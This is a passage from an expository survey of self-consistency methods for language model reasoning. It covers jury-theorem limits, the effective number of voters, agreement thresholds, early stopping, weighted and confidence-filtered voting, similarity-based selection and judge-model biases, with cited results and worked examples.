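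The encyclopedia gives a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann for this situation with two options. The common facts favour the truth if each voter is right more than half of the time given those facts. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the facts favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. For example, if the evidence is good in 70 percent of trials, where each voter is right 80 percent of the time, and misleading in the other 30 percent, where each voter is right 20 percent of the time, a single voter is right in 62 percent of trials. A majority's accuracy approaches 70 percent but can't exceed it, however large the group.

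With more than two options, the limit is the probability that the common facts make the correct answer the mode. For one model on a benchmark, this is the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call it the modal ceiling.

### The effective number of voters

Researchers often summarise correlation by converting n correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones. The statistician Leslie Kish set out the formula in 1965 for survey sampling, where people from one household tend to give similar answers.

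n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the correctness of any two voters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a derivation for votes. If each voter is right with probability p, the share of correct votes among n independent voters has variance p(1 − p)/n. Correlation adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for every pair, so the variance becomes p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent voters that would give the same variance.

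With ρ = 0.1, 10 voters count as 5.3 independent voters and 100 count as 9.2. The limit is 1/ρ, so no number of voters counts as more than 10. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine different models, whose average correlation of about 0.39 reduces them to roughly two independent votes.

The formula assumes that all voters have the same accuracy. If the correlation differs between pairs, ρ is the average correlation, and the maximum of 1/ρ holds only if that average does not shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows.

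The larger limitation is that the formula describes the variance of the share of correct votes, and groups with the same variance can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model voters who keep copying one another and a few who never change their vote. With three of these fixed voters on the correct side and two on the wrong side, each voter is right 60 percent of the time and the correlation is 1/6. The majority of a very large group is then right 69 percent of the time.

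*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a different mechanism, in which the whole group sometimes copies a single vote and otherwise votes independently. If it copies one time in six, each voter can again be right 60 percent of the time, with the same correlation of 1/6. But the majority's accuracy approaches 93 percent, because the voters are independent five times in six. The effective number of voters approaches six in both groups. Six independent voters with 60 percent accuracy would reach 68 percent, which is close to the first group's result but far from the second's.

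The formula is even less informative for repeated samples on one question, because their correlation is close to zero and 40 traces count as 40 votes whether the most common answer is right or wrong. Bay and Yearick recommend the effective number for a different purpose, estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. With a pooled correlation of about 0.5, thousands of samples on one problem count as about two independent observations, so testing more problems is a better use of computation.

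### The agreement level that certifies an answer

The mode condition refers to the correct answer, which the user does not know, and the user can observe only how strongly the traces agree. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out when high agreement proves that the mode is correct. Their result also depends on L, a measure of how widely the errors are spread.

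Let c be the probability of the correct answer, so the error mass, the total probability of the wrong answers, is 1 − c. Suppose each wrong answer holds at most 1/L of the error mass, so its probability is at most (1 − c)/L. Since c is at least zero, no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L. A mode with a probability above 1/L must therefore be correct.

On the question with six equally likely wrong answers, L is 6 and the threshold is about 17 percent, so the most common answer, at 40 percent, must be correct. On the question with one wrong answer, L is 1 and the threshold is 100 percent, which no answer can exceed. If the errors split evenly between two answers, any answer above 50 percent must be correct.

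L depends on which answer is correct, so the user would need to know the answer already to choose the right threshold. Suppose that one answer has a probability of 60 percent and four others have 10 percent each. If the leading answer is correct, the errors split evenly four ways and L is 4, so the leading answer passes the 25 percent threshold and is certified. If one of the other four is correct, the leading answer holds 60 of the 90 percentage points that belong to wrong answers. L is then only 1.5, the threshold is 67 percent, and nothing is certified.

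Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on questions with known answers and applying the resulting threshold elsewhere. They measured it on three open chart-reading models, using a program that drew the same data in eight styles and asked the same question about each drawing. Among multiple-choice and similar questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, giving thresholds of 75 and 67 percent. In 27 to 31 percent of these cases L was exactly 1, so no level of agreement would have been enough.

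A threshold based on the median L no longer guarantees that the most common answer is right, because many questions have a smaller L and need a higher threshold. In the same experiments, between 8 and 14 percent of the answers with the highest agreement were wrong. L can also change after it is measured. Khanbayov and Kurban found that training a model on its own majority answers reduced its accuracy, and they warn that such training concentrates the model's errors, which affects the threshold.

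### Agreement in small samples

The threshold applies to the true probability of the mode, but a user sees only the agreement rate, which is the leading answer's share of a handful of traces. This rate is too high on average, because the leading answer always has at least as many votes as the true mode and sometimes, by chance, has more.

Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with four answers whose probabilities are 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent. Two traces match with probability 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. The agreement rate is 100 percent when they match and 50 percent when they don't, so it averages 67 percent, 17 points above the most common answer's true probability of 50 percent. With eight traces the excess falls to about 4 points. Very small samples also have a minimum agreement rate that doesn't depend on the model, since three traces with three different answers still give 33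 percent.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest counting matching pairs instead. K traces form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the pairwise rate is the share of pairs whose answers match. Its expected value is the sum of the squared answer probabilities for any number of traces, so it has no small-sample bias. In the example it is 34 percent.

If the true pairwise rate is A, the mode's probability lies between A and √A, or between 34 and 58 percent in the example. Someone with a trustworthy L could therefore require A to exceed 1/L, which is stricter than the original test. An estimate of A from a few traces is right on average but still noisy.

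On the chart questions, the pairwise rate was 9 to 11 points lower than the ordinary agreement rate. Part of that gap comes from the definitions rather than bias, because A is lower than the mode's probability unless all traces agree. The choice of rate hardly affected the ranking of answers. The two rates separated right from wrong answers about equally well for two of the models, and the pairwise rate was very slightly worse for the third.

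Bay and Yearick use the reciprocal of A, which they call the effective number of answers, as a guide to how many samples a vote needs. For the two questions with 40 percent accuracy, it is 4.5 when the errors scatter and 1.9 when they coincide. The second question needs more samples despite its lower number, because its two leading answers are closer in frequency. The gap between those frequencies is a better guide, although it also has to be estimated from the traces.

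## Stopping early, weighting votes and discarding weak traces

Plain voting with a fixed budget uses as many traces on a question the model always answers the same way as on one where two answers are nearly tied. It also counts flawed traces as much as sound ones. Some researchers therefore stop sampling once the result looks settled, and others weight traces unequally or discard some.

### Stopping when the lead looks safe

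*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one trace at a time and checks after each whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. The check uses only the vote counts of the leader, v1, and the runner-up, v2. Let θ be the leader's share of the votes that these two answers would receive if sampling never stopped. The rule starts with a uniform prior, which treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the votes are counted, Bayes' theorem gives θ a Beta distribution with parameters v1 + 1 and v2 + 1, whose density is proportional to θ^v1 × (1 − θ)^v2. Sampling stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold, 95 percent in the experiments.

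This probability equals the chance that v1 + v2 + 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most v1 heads. At 4–0 there are five tosses, and only five heads would exceed the limit of four, so the probability is 31/32, or 0.969, and sampling stops. At 5–1 there are seven tosses, and 8 of the 128 possible sequences have more than five heads, so the probability is 0.938 and sampling continues. At 6–1 the probability is 0.965, and sampling stops.

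| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Probability that the leader is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.962 |

The rule ignores all other answers, so a tally of 6–1–1–1 also ends sampling. Aggarwal and colleagues tried a version that uses a Dirichlet distribution to cover every answer seen so far. It gave similar results but took much more computation.

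The 0.969 is an average over questions whose θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rule does worse on close ones. If two answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the first four traces agree 15.5 percent of the time, and in about one in six of those cases they agree on the less common answer. The 0.969 is the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one, which may still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 95 percent of its traces, sampling stops on that answer after four traces about 81 percent of the time.

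On average across 17 reasoning and coding datasets and three models, the stopping rule used 3.3 times fewer traces than sampling a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 10.0 traces per question instead of 40, and its accuracy fell from 76.4 to 76.2 percent. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, needed 21.7 traces per question.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, proposed a simpler rule that needs no probability model. The program samples traces in windows of five, or eight on the harder MATH dataset, and stops when all the answers in a window match. If no window is unanimous, it votes over all 40 traces (64 on MATH). With GPT-4, the method used 8.0 traces per question on GSM8K and 42.4 on MATH, and its accuracy matched that of the full vote to two decimal places on both. It saves very few traces when a model's answers seldom agree.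 Llama-2 7B, which solved under 8 percent of the MATH problems, used 62.5 of the 64 traces per question.

Li and colleagues estimate that all eight answers in a window agree on something other than the mode at most 0.2 percent of the time. They use a normal approximation, which is rough for so few samples. An answer that is not the mode has a probability of at most one half, so the exact limit is 1 in 256 per window of eight, or 1 in 32 per window of five, and a question can go through eight windows. The measured losses were small, at most 0.19 points, because most questions are far from this worst case.

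Later rules add other evidence to the count. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates traces that reason in words with traces that write a program, and treats agreement between the two kinds as a strong signal. It also runs the Beta test, for questions that suit only one kind of trace. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* shows that the error of a vote falls as a power of the number of samples, and proves that a limited number of samples reduces error more when difficult questions receive more of them.

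### Temperature changes the speed and the answer

A higher temperature makes the model's answers more varied, so a vote usually needs more traces to settle. It can also change which answer wins.

Suppose a model can open a solution in three ways. At temperature 1, it picks one opening 40 percent of the time, and that opening leads to a wrong answer. It picks each of the other two 30 percent of the time, and both lead to the correct answer. The correct answer therefore has a probability of 60 percent. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable opening, so the correct answer falls to 53 percent at temperature 0.5 and to 43 percent at 0.3, where it is less likely than the wrong one. At 0.1 the wrong answer has a probability of 90 percent, and a vote settles on it within a few traces.

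Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, measured how temperature affects the accuracy of single traces and of votes on mathematics problems. As the temperature rose, single traces became less accurate, but a vote with enough samples to converge became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. The best temperature was lower with fewer samples, so a user who can sample only five traces should set a lower temperature than one who can sample 40.

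They also tested a method that adjusts the temperature during sampling. It draws five traces, lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the two leading answers are close, raises it by 0.1 if they are far apart, and repeats the adjustment halfway through the budget. With 40 traces on MATH, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten starting temperatures, from 51.8 to 53.2 percent. Accuracy at the best starting temperature rose only from 54.9 to 55.1 percent, so most of the benefit comes from correcting a badly chosen temperature.

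### What extra samples buy on recent models

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) reports accuracy and token use for Qwen3 models, which can run with or without long reasoning. The table shows results on MATH-500. The last column is eight times the average trace length.

| Model | Reasoning | Tokens per trace | One trace | Vote among eight | Tokens for eight |
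|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1,200 | 84.4% | 89.4% | 9,600 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 5,251 | 94.8% | 96.4% | 42,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 878 | 85.4% | 89.8% | 7,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 4,376 | 95.8% | 97.0% | 35,000 |

At both sizes, one trace with reasoning was more accurate than a vote among eight without it, and it used little more than half the tokens. Voting among eight traces with reasoning added between one and two points but used eight times as many tokens as a single one. The gain was larger on AIME, where the four reasoning models Althoubi tested improved by 9.2 points on average with a vote among eight traces.

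In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 traces and argued that voting has become wasteful. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining several facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points, or one of the 250 questions Loo used, while using about 20 times the tokens. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98 percent with one trace to 99.2 with three and 99.6 with 15. Three traces therefore removed three-fifths of the model's errors, and 15 removed four-fifths.

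Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten traces and fell slightly with more than 15. Loo attributes the fall to noise from the extra traces, but it may come from the judgement of a second model, which chose the most consistent answer. If the answers were simply counted, extra traces could lower accuracy only on questions where the correct answer is not the one Flash-Lite gives most often. The fall is small and could also be chance.

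In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) found that voting among five traces raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 78 to 90 percent and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78 to 74.3 percent. These baselines are implausibly low, since a single trace from the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B scores 90 percent on GSM8K. Mehta capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and the program took the last number in the text when it found no marked answer, so it may have counted intermediate results from unfinished traces as final answers. The figures are therefore poor evidence of whether voting helps or hurts accuracy.

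### Giving some votes more weight

A weighted vote returns

arg max_a Σ_i w_i · 1(a_i = a)

where w_i is the weight of trace i. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain vote. The weights can come from the probabilities of the tokens, which added nothing in the 2022 experiments, from the model's own estimate that its answer is right, or from a separate score.

Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, a 2025 method, weights votes by the model's own confidence in each answer. According to Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, the program asks the model whether each answer is true, takes the probability it gives to "true", and rescales these probabilities into weights. The method matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40 percent fewer samples on average. A related method, ReASC, uses confidence to decide when to stop sampling. It accepts a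 single trace if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise gives confident traces more weight in the Beta distribution.

Both depend on how informative the estimate is, which varies between models. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B's estimate had an AUROC of 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing.

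Marina and colleagues trained a small ranking program on questions with known answers. It scores each candidate answer using five features:

- the length of the answer
- its vote count relative to the leader's
- its closeness in meaning to the other answers
- how well each reasoning step fits the rest of its trace
- how many intermediate stages its traces share

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ranker with 18 samples was more accurate than a plain vote with 99 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying obscurity. On MATH-500 it was only about as accurate as other methods. One example question asks who wrote the novel *Intensity*. The model answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. King was also closer in meaning to the other answers, so choosing by similarity alone would also have given the wrong author.

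A judge model can supply the weights as well. *Joint Consistency* used one to score solutions that many models had submitted to MathArena, on problems selected because most of the models got them wrong. A plain vote levelled off at about 36 percent accuracy, and a vote weighted by the judge's scores at about 62.5 percent.

A weighted vote can fail even when the judge scores the correct solution highest. One problem asks for the number of ways to walk through a grid of 30 cells, visiting each once. Of six models, four answered 2, one answered 128, and one gave the correct answer, 254. The judge scored the correct solution 1.0, the 128 solution 0.9, and the other four 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Those four add up to 1.2, so the weighted vote returned 2. *Joint Consistency* instead has the judge compare pairs of solutions and picks the answer that wins the most comparisons. This gave the correct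 answer here and reached 85.6 percent on the hard problems, but judging cost $1.85, compared with $0.83 for scoring solutions individually.

The better rule can depend on the model that writes the answers. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain vote with selection by an outside scorer on MathVista, a test of mathematics questions about images. The vote did better for all three open models, by 4 to 7 points, while the scorer did better for the two commercial models, by 1.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-4o mini.

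### Ranked and delegated votes

In ranked voting, each trace lists several answers in order of preference. Suppose four traces rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A plain vote picks A, which has four first places. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its two votes to B, which then wins by 5 to 4. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with 12 points to 8 for A and 7 for C. Ranked voting helps if a trace's second choice carries information about the correct answer. Sakai and colleagues describe the gains in earlier experiments as modest.

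Their own method lets groups of traces delegate their votes, as citizens might to someone they trust. They drew 128 traces per question from Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro and split them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, and the more its traces agree, the more of its vote it keeps. It passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning, which the method finds by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. Those groups keep or pass on what they receive in the same way until every vote has settled on an answer.

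Delegation scored 42.2 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for a majority vote among the 16 groups. An oracle choosing among the groups' answers would have reached 44.7 percent. On the harder questions, delegation was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times. All of the gain came from letting divided groups keep less of their vote. Giving more weight to better groups when passing votes on did not help.

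However, the baseline in this comparison is weaker than ordinary self-consistency. It uses 16 group answers, so a group that agrees 8–0 counts the same as one that splits 3–2–2–1. A direct count of all 128 traces would keep that difference, and delegation may only be recovering information that the grouping discarded.

### Discarding traces with a weak passage

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, discard whole traces. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence value for each token. At position i it takes the 20 most probable next tokens and computes

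C_i = −(1/20) Σ_j log P_i(j)

where P_i(j) is the probability of the j-th of these tokens. The value is high when the model strongly prefers one token, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. If 20 tokens are equally likely, C is 3.0. If one has almost all the probability and the others have one in 100 million each, C is about 17.5.

Averaging C over a whole trace can hide a short passage where the reasoning breaks down. Fu and colleagues therefore average C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and score the trace by its lowest window, or by the average of the lowest tenth of its windows. A third score, tail confidence, uses only the last 2,048 tokens. On 30 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 4,096 traces each, the lowest-tenth and tail scores separated correct from incorrect traces better than the whole-trace average.

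In the offline version, the model first finishes all its traces, typically 512 per problem. The program then ranks them by confidence, keeps the top 10 percent or the top 90 percent, and takes a weighted vote among those. The table shows accuracy in percent, with tail confidence as the confidence measure. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI.

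| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Average of 23 model and test pairs | 83.0 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

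Weighting alone changed almost nothing. Keeping only the most confident tenth of traces raised accuracy in 16 of the 23 pairs and lowered it in six. The losses occur when a model is more confident in wrong traces than in right ones. Fu and colleagues suggest keeping the top 90 percent as a safer setting, although it gains little. Scoring traces by only their first tenth and keeping the top 10 percent lowered average accuracy to 81.9, presumably because early tokens mostly restate the problem and plan.

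The online version saves tokens by cutting traces short. The model first completes 16 traces, and the program records the lowest window in each. It then sets a threshold that only the best tenth of these traces would pass in the aggressive setting, DeepConf-low, or that nine-tenths would pass in the cautious one, DeepConf-high. The program ends any new trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold, because a trace's score is its lowest window and a later recovery would not raise it. After each completed trace, the program checks whether the leading answer holds at least 95 percent of the vote weight, and stops sampling if it does. This is stricter than the Beta rule, which can stop at 6–1.

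Token counts below are in hundreds of millions for all 30 problems of a test, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model and test | Plain vote of 512 | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 3.55 (86.7%) | 1.45 (86.7%) | 0.78 (92.5%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 2.00 (84.8%) | 0.88 (86.4%) | 0.66 (89.5%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 3.23 (97.1%) | 1.42 (97.0%) | 0.49 (97.9%) |
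| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 4.09 (92.8%) | 2.78 (93.0%) | 0.97 (92.0%) |

Much of this saving comes from stopping at consensus, which a plain vote could do too. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, DeepConf-high without the consensus check used 194 million tokens, only 3 percent fewer than the plain vote. Adding the check reduced that to 88 million. For DeepConf-low, cutting weak traces saved 30 percent, and the check then halved what remained. With a cap of 32 traces instead of 512, the check saved only 15 percent for DeepConf-low, because 16 of the 32 are warm-up traces that always run to the end.

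### A test of 280 weighted votes

Althoubi tested weighted voting more broadly and found almost no benefit. The test covered eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight traces per question. Six methods each weighted votes by one signal, such as token probabilities, trace length or the number of hedging words, and a seventh combined all six signals using a formula fitted on MATH-500. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five reached the 5 percent significance level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

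The significance tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the weighted and plain votes reached the same result in 98.5 percent of 65,576 decisions. They differed in about 1,010 decisions across 280 combinations, an average of fewer than four each, and a test on four decisions can't reach the 5 percent level even if all four favour the weighted vote. The small number of changes is a more important result than the tests. Where the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other cases, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points overall.

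A weighting rule tuned on one type of model may worsen results on another. In Althoubi's fitted formula for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer tokens counted in an answer's favour with reasoning switched off and against it with reasoning switched on.

This result agrees with that of Fu and colleagues, whose weighted votes without filtering also barely differed from a plain count. It does not settle whether filtering works, because Althoubi tested only weights and excluded methods that filter the samples. Weighting and filtering can give different answers from the same traces. Suppose 60 traces give a wrong answer with an average confidence of 15, and 40 give the correct answer with an average of 17. The wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 900 to 680. But if seven of the ten most confident traces are correct, a vote among those ten returns the correct answer.

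Eight traces are also too few to test this kind of filter. Keeping the top tenth of 512 traces leaves about 51 votes, but a tenth of eight is less than one trace, so filtering would mean trusting the single most confident trace. Althoubi's signals also did not include the lowest-window score that DeepConf relies on.

The evidence for filtering is thin. Fu and colleagues repeated each experiment 64 times, but they resampled traces for the same problems, and each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 97.0 to 99.9 percent on AIME 2025 is less than one problem. DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 points on HMMT is about four problems and harder to dismiss, but the same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on that test by four points. When the filter used average confidence over the whole trace instead, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9 to 80.3 percent. A user who does not know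 the answers cannot tell in advance whether filtering will help or hurt.

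## Comparing and merging free-form answers

Voting works only if a program can recognise when two answers are equal. Two good summaries of one report almost never share their wording, two valid proofs of a theorem may use different arguments, and two correct programs can differ on every line. Under exact matching, each such output gets one vote, so the count can't pick a winner. Some methods measure similarity instead and return the sampled output most similar to the rest. Others merge the samples into a new output, which can be correct even if every sample contains a mistake.

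### The output closest to the others

The general rule for choosing by similarity is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers used in speech recognition and machine translation long before chatbots. The Bayes risk of an output is the average loss a user should expect from choosing it. Nobody knows the correct output, so the method treats each of the model's samples as if it might be the correct one, and returns the sample that is on average most similar to the others:

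arg max_i (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} s(y_i, y_j)

Here y_1 to y_N are the samples and s measures similarity. If s is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the sum counts the other samples with the same answer, and the rule becomes ordinary majority voting.

Suppose a model is sampled four times and lists the countries that border Switzerland each time. The similarity s of two lists is the number of countries they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

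| Sample | Countries listed | Average similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Austria, France, Germany, Italy | 0.60 |
| B | Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Liechtenstein | 0.64 |
| C | France, Germany, Italy, Liechtenstein | 0.60 |
| D | Belgium, France, Germany | 0.38 |

No two lists match, so an exact-match vote is a four-way tie. The similarity rule returns B, the only complete list.

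If most samples share a mistake, they also resemble one another, and the rule returns one of them, as a vote would. Unlike a vote, the rule also counts partial similarity, so it can favour a compromise. Suppose three of six samples recommend one treatment, two recommend another, and one vaguely mentions both. Let the similarity be 0.9 within each group, 0 between the groups, and 0.5 between the vague answer and everything else. The rule then returns the vague answer, because its average similarity to the other samples is 0.50, compared with 0.46 for each answer in the largest group. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) averages exp(s/0.5) instead of the similarity s, which gives close neighbours much more weight. In this example, each answer in the largest group would score 3.36 and the vague answer 2.72.

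### Ways to measure similarity

Programs are the easiest outputs to compare because a computer can run them. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to run every candidate program on the same inputs, group the programs that return the same outputs, and pick one from the largest group. Unlike a unit test, this does not require anyone to know the correct output. But the inputs have to expose differences between the programs. If the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, every candidate may return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, while the list 5, 5, 4 separates programs that return 5 from those that return 4. When the task description supplies too few inputs, some methods generate more.

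Software can group short factual answers by testing whether they entail each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The signing took place in Paris" and "The signing took place in the French capital" entail each other, so they count as one answer. "The signing took place in France" follows from both but entails neither, so it forms its own group. Comparing ten answers takes up to 90 checks, two for each of the 45 pairs. The test is too strict for long explanations, which seldom entail each other because each usually includes a detail that the other leaves out.

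An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares two embeddings by the angle between them. General-purpose embeddings of two solutions to the same problem may be close even if the solutions end in different numbers, so Oh and Lee trained an embedding to group responses by final answer. They add six special tokens to the end of each response and average the model's internal values at those tokens. Training pulls together the embeddings of responses with the same final answer and pushes apart the others. It changes only the six tokens, not the rest of the model. The method adds less than 1 percent to the running time because the model has already processed the response while writing it.

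With ten samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the trained embedding averaged 72.3 percent accuracy on six short-answer tests, compared with 72.2 percent for exact-match voting and 70.0 percent for a measure based on shared words. The shared-word measure did worst on MATH, at 45.6 percent compared with 52.5 percent for voting, presumably because two solutions can share nearly all their words and still reach different answers. The differences were smaller on long answers and code. For Qwen3-8B, the shared-word measure scored slightly higher than the embedding, at 75.4 percent compared with 74.9 percent.

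### Universal Self-Consistency

Chen and colleagues proposed having the model make the comparison. In Universal Self-Consistency, the software numbers the sampled responses and puts them all into one prompt, which instructs the model to reply with the number of the most consistent response based on majority consensus. On one test question, which called for a list of entities, no two responses gave the same list. The model picked the response whose entities appeared most often in the others, much as the similarity rule does with the lists of countries.

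The table gives results for eight responses per question. The vote is over extracted answers for mathematics, and over program outputs for BIRD-SQL (database queries) and ARCADE (Python code for data analysis). TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of answers that a trained grading model rated truthful.

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Vote | Universal Self-Consistency |
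|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MATH | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, BIRD-SQL | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, ARCADE | 26.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| PaLM 2-L, TruthfulQA | 62.1 | not possible | 67.7 |

The method performed almost as well as voting where voting was possible, and for code it did so without running the code. It still fell well short of an oracle that always selects the best response available, which would have scored 57.2 percent on MATH with PaLM 2-L and 93.8 percent on TruthfulQA.

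The instruction can also ask for something other than agreement. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4. Greedy decoding scored 38.8.

The extra model call has to read every candidate, so the length of text the model can process limits the number of samples. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of responses rose from eight to 16, which Chen and colleagues attribute to long prompts and the model's imperfect counting. Oh and Lee found that with ten candidates, the extra call increased running time by 7 to 18 percent and memory use by 8 to 20 percent, depending on the model. The method also returns no vote count that could serve as a measure of confidence.

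Small models seem to be poor at finding the most common answer. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B picked a response with that answer for 72.2 percent of questions, compared with 64.2 percent for a random choice. Its accuracy was 44.8 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for a majority vote. Llama-3.3-70B found the most common answer 91.1 percent of the time, and its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the vote's.

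### Order, repetition and style

A model that chooses among texts may respond to features unrelated to their content, such as their order. Chen and colleagues shuffled the responses into five random orders and found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Individual choices may still have changed, however, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

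Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, studied the individual choices of judge models. They collected traces on 220 competition problems from four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and used the same models as judges. A judge saw one trace for each distinct answer and chose the one it judged correct. The researchers then asked the judge again, with the prompt either changed or unchanged.

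| Second prompt | Wrong choices that changed | Correct choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| Candidates in reverse order | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Main rival answer shown twice, as an exact copy | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| Main rival answer supported by a second, different trace | 59.8% | 19.1% |

The judges often changed their choices even when the prompt stayed the same, and reversing the order added only 2 to 4 points. The exact copy added 12 points for wrong choices and 7 for correct ones, although it contained no new evidence. Repetition evidently influenced these judges more than order did. The model in Universal Self-Consistency is supposed to respond to repetition, but repetition distracts a judge that is supposed to weigh each argument on its merits.

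The candidates' writing style also affected the judges' accuracy. When a model first rewrote all the candidates in the same plain prose, accuracy rose in eight of 12 combinations of judge and candidate pool, by up to 5.7 points. It fell in three, by up to 2.8 points, and stayed the same in one.

### Voting on claims

Any method that returns one of the samples also returns that sample's mistakes. For a long answer, software can instead split every sample into short claims, group the equivalent ones and keep those that appear in enough samples. Atomic Self-Consistency (2024) does this, then has a model write a new answer from the remaining claims.

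Suppose a model writes five short biographies of Marie Curie. All five place her birth in Warsaw, four date it to 1867 and one to 1876, and two mention that she taught at the Sorbonne. Keeping only claims that appear in at least three biographies removes the wrong date, but it also removes the true claim about the Sorbonne. A threshold of two would keep that claim. Choosing a threshold is harder than in an ordinary vote because a biography that omits a claim does not contradict it, so a low count can mean either that the claim is false or that it is true but often left out.

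Fine-Grained Self-Consistency looks for agreement between segments of the responses, and the model writes a new response from them. Oh and Lee note that this takes extra time because the model must generate another full answer. In reasoning, the equivalent of a claim is a step, and *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the steps that recur across traces.

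### Writing a new solution from several traces

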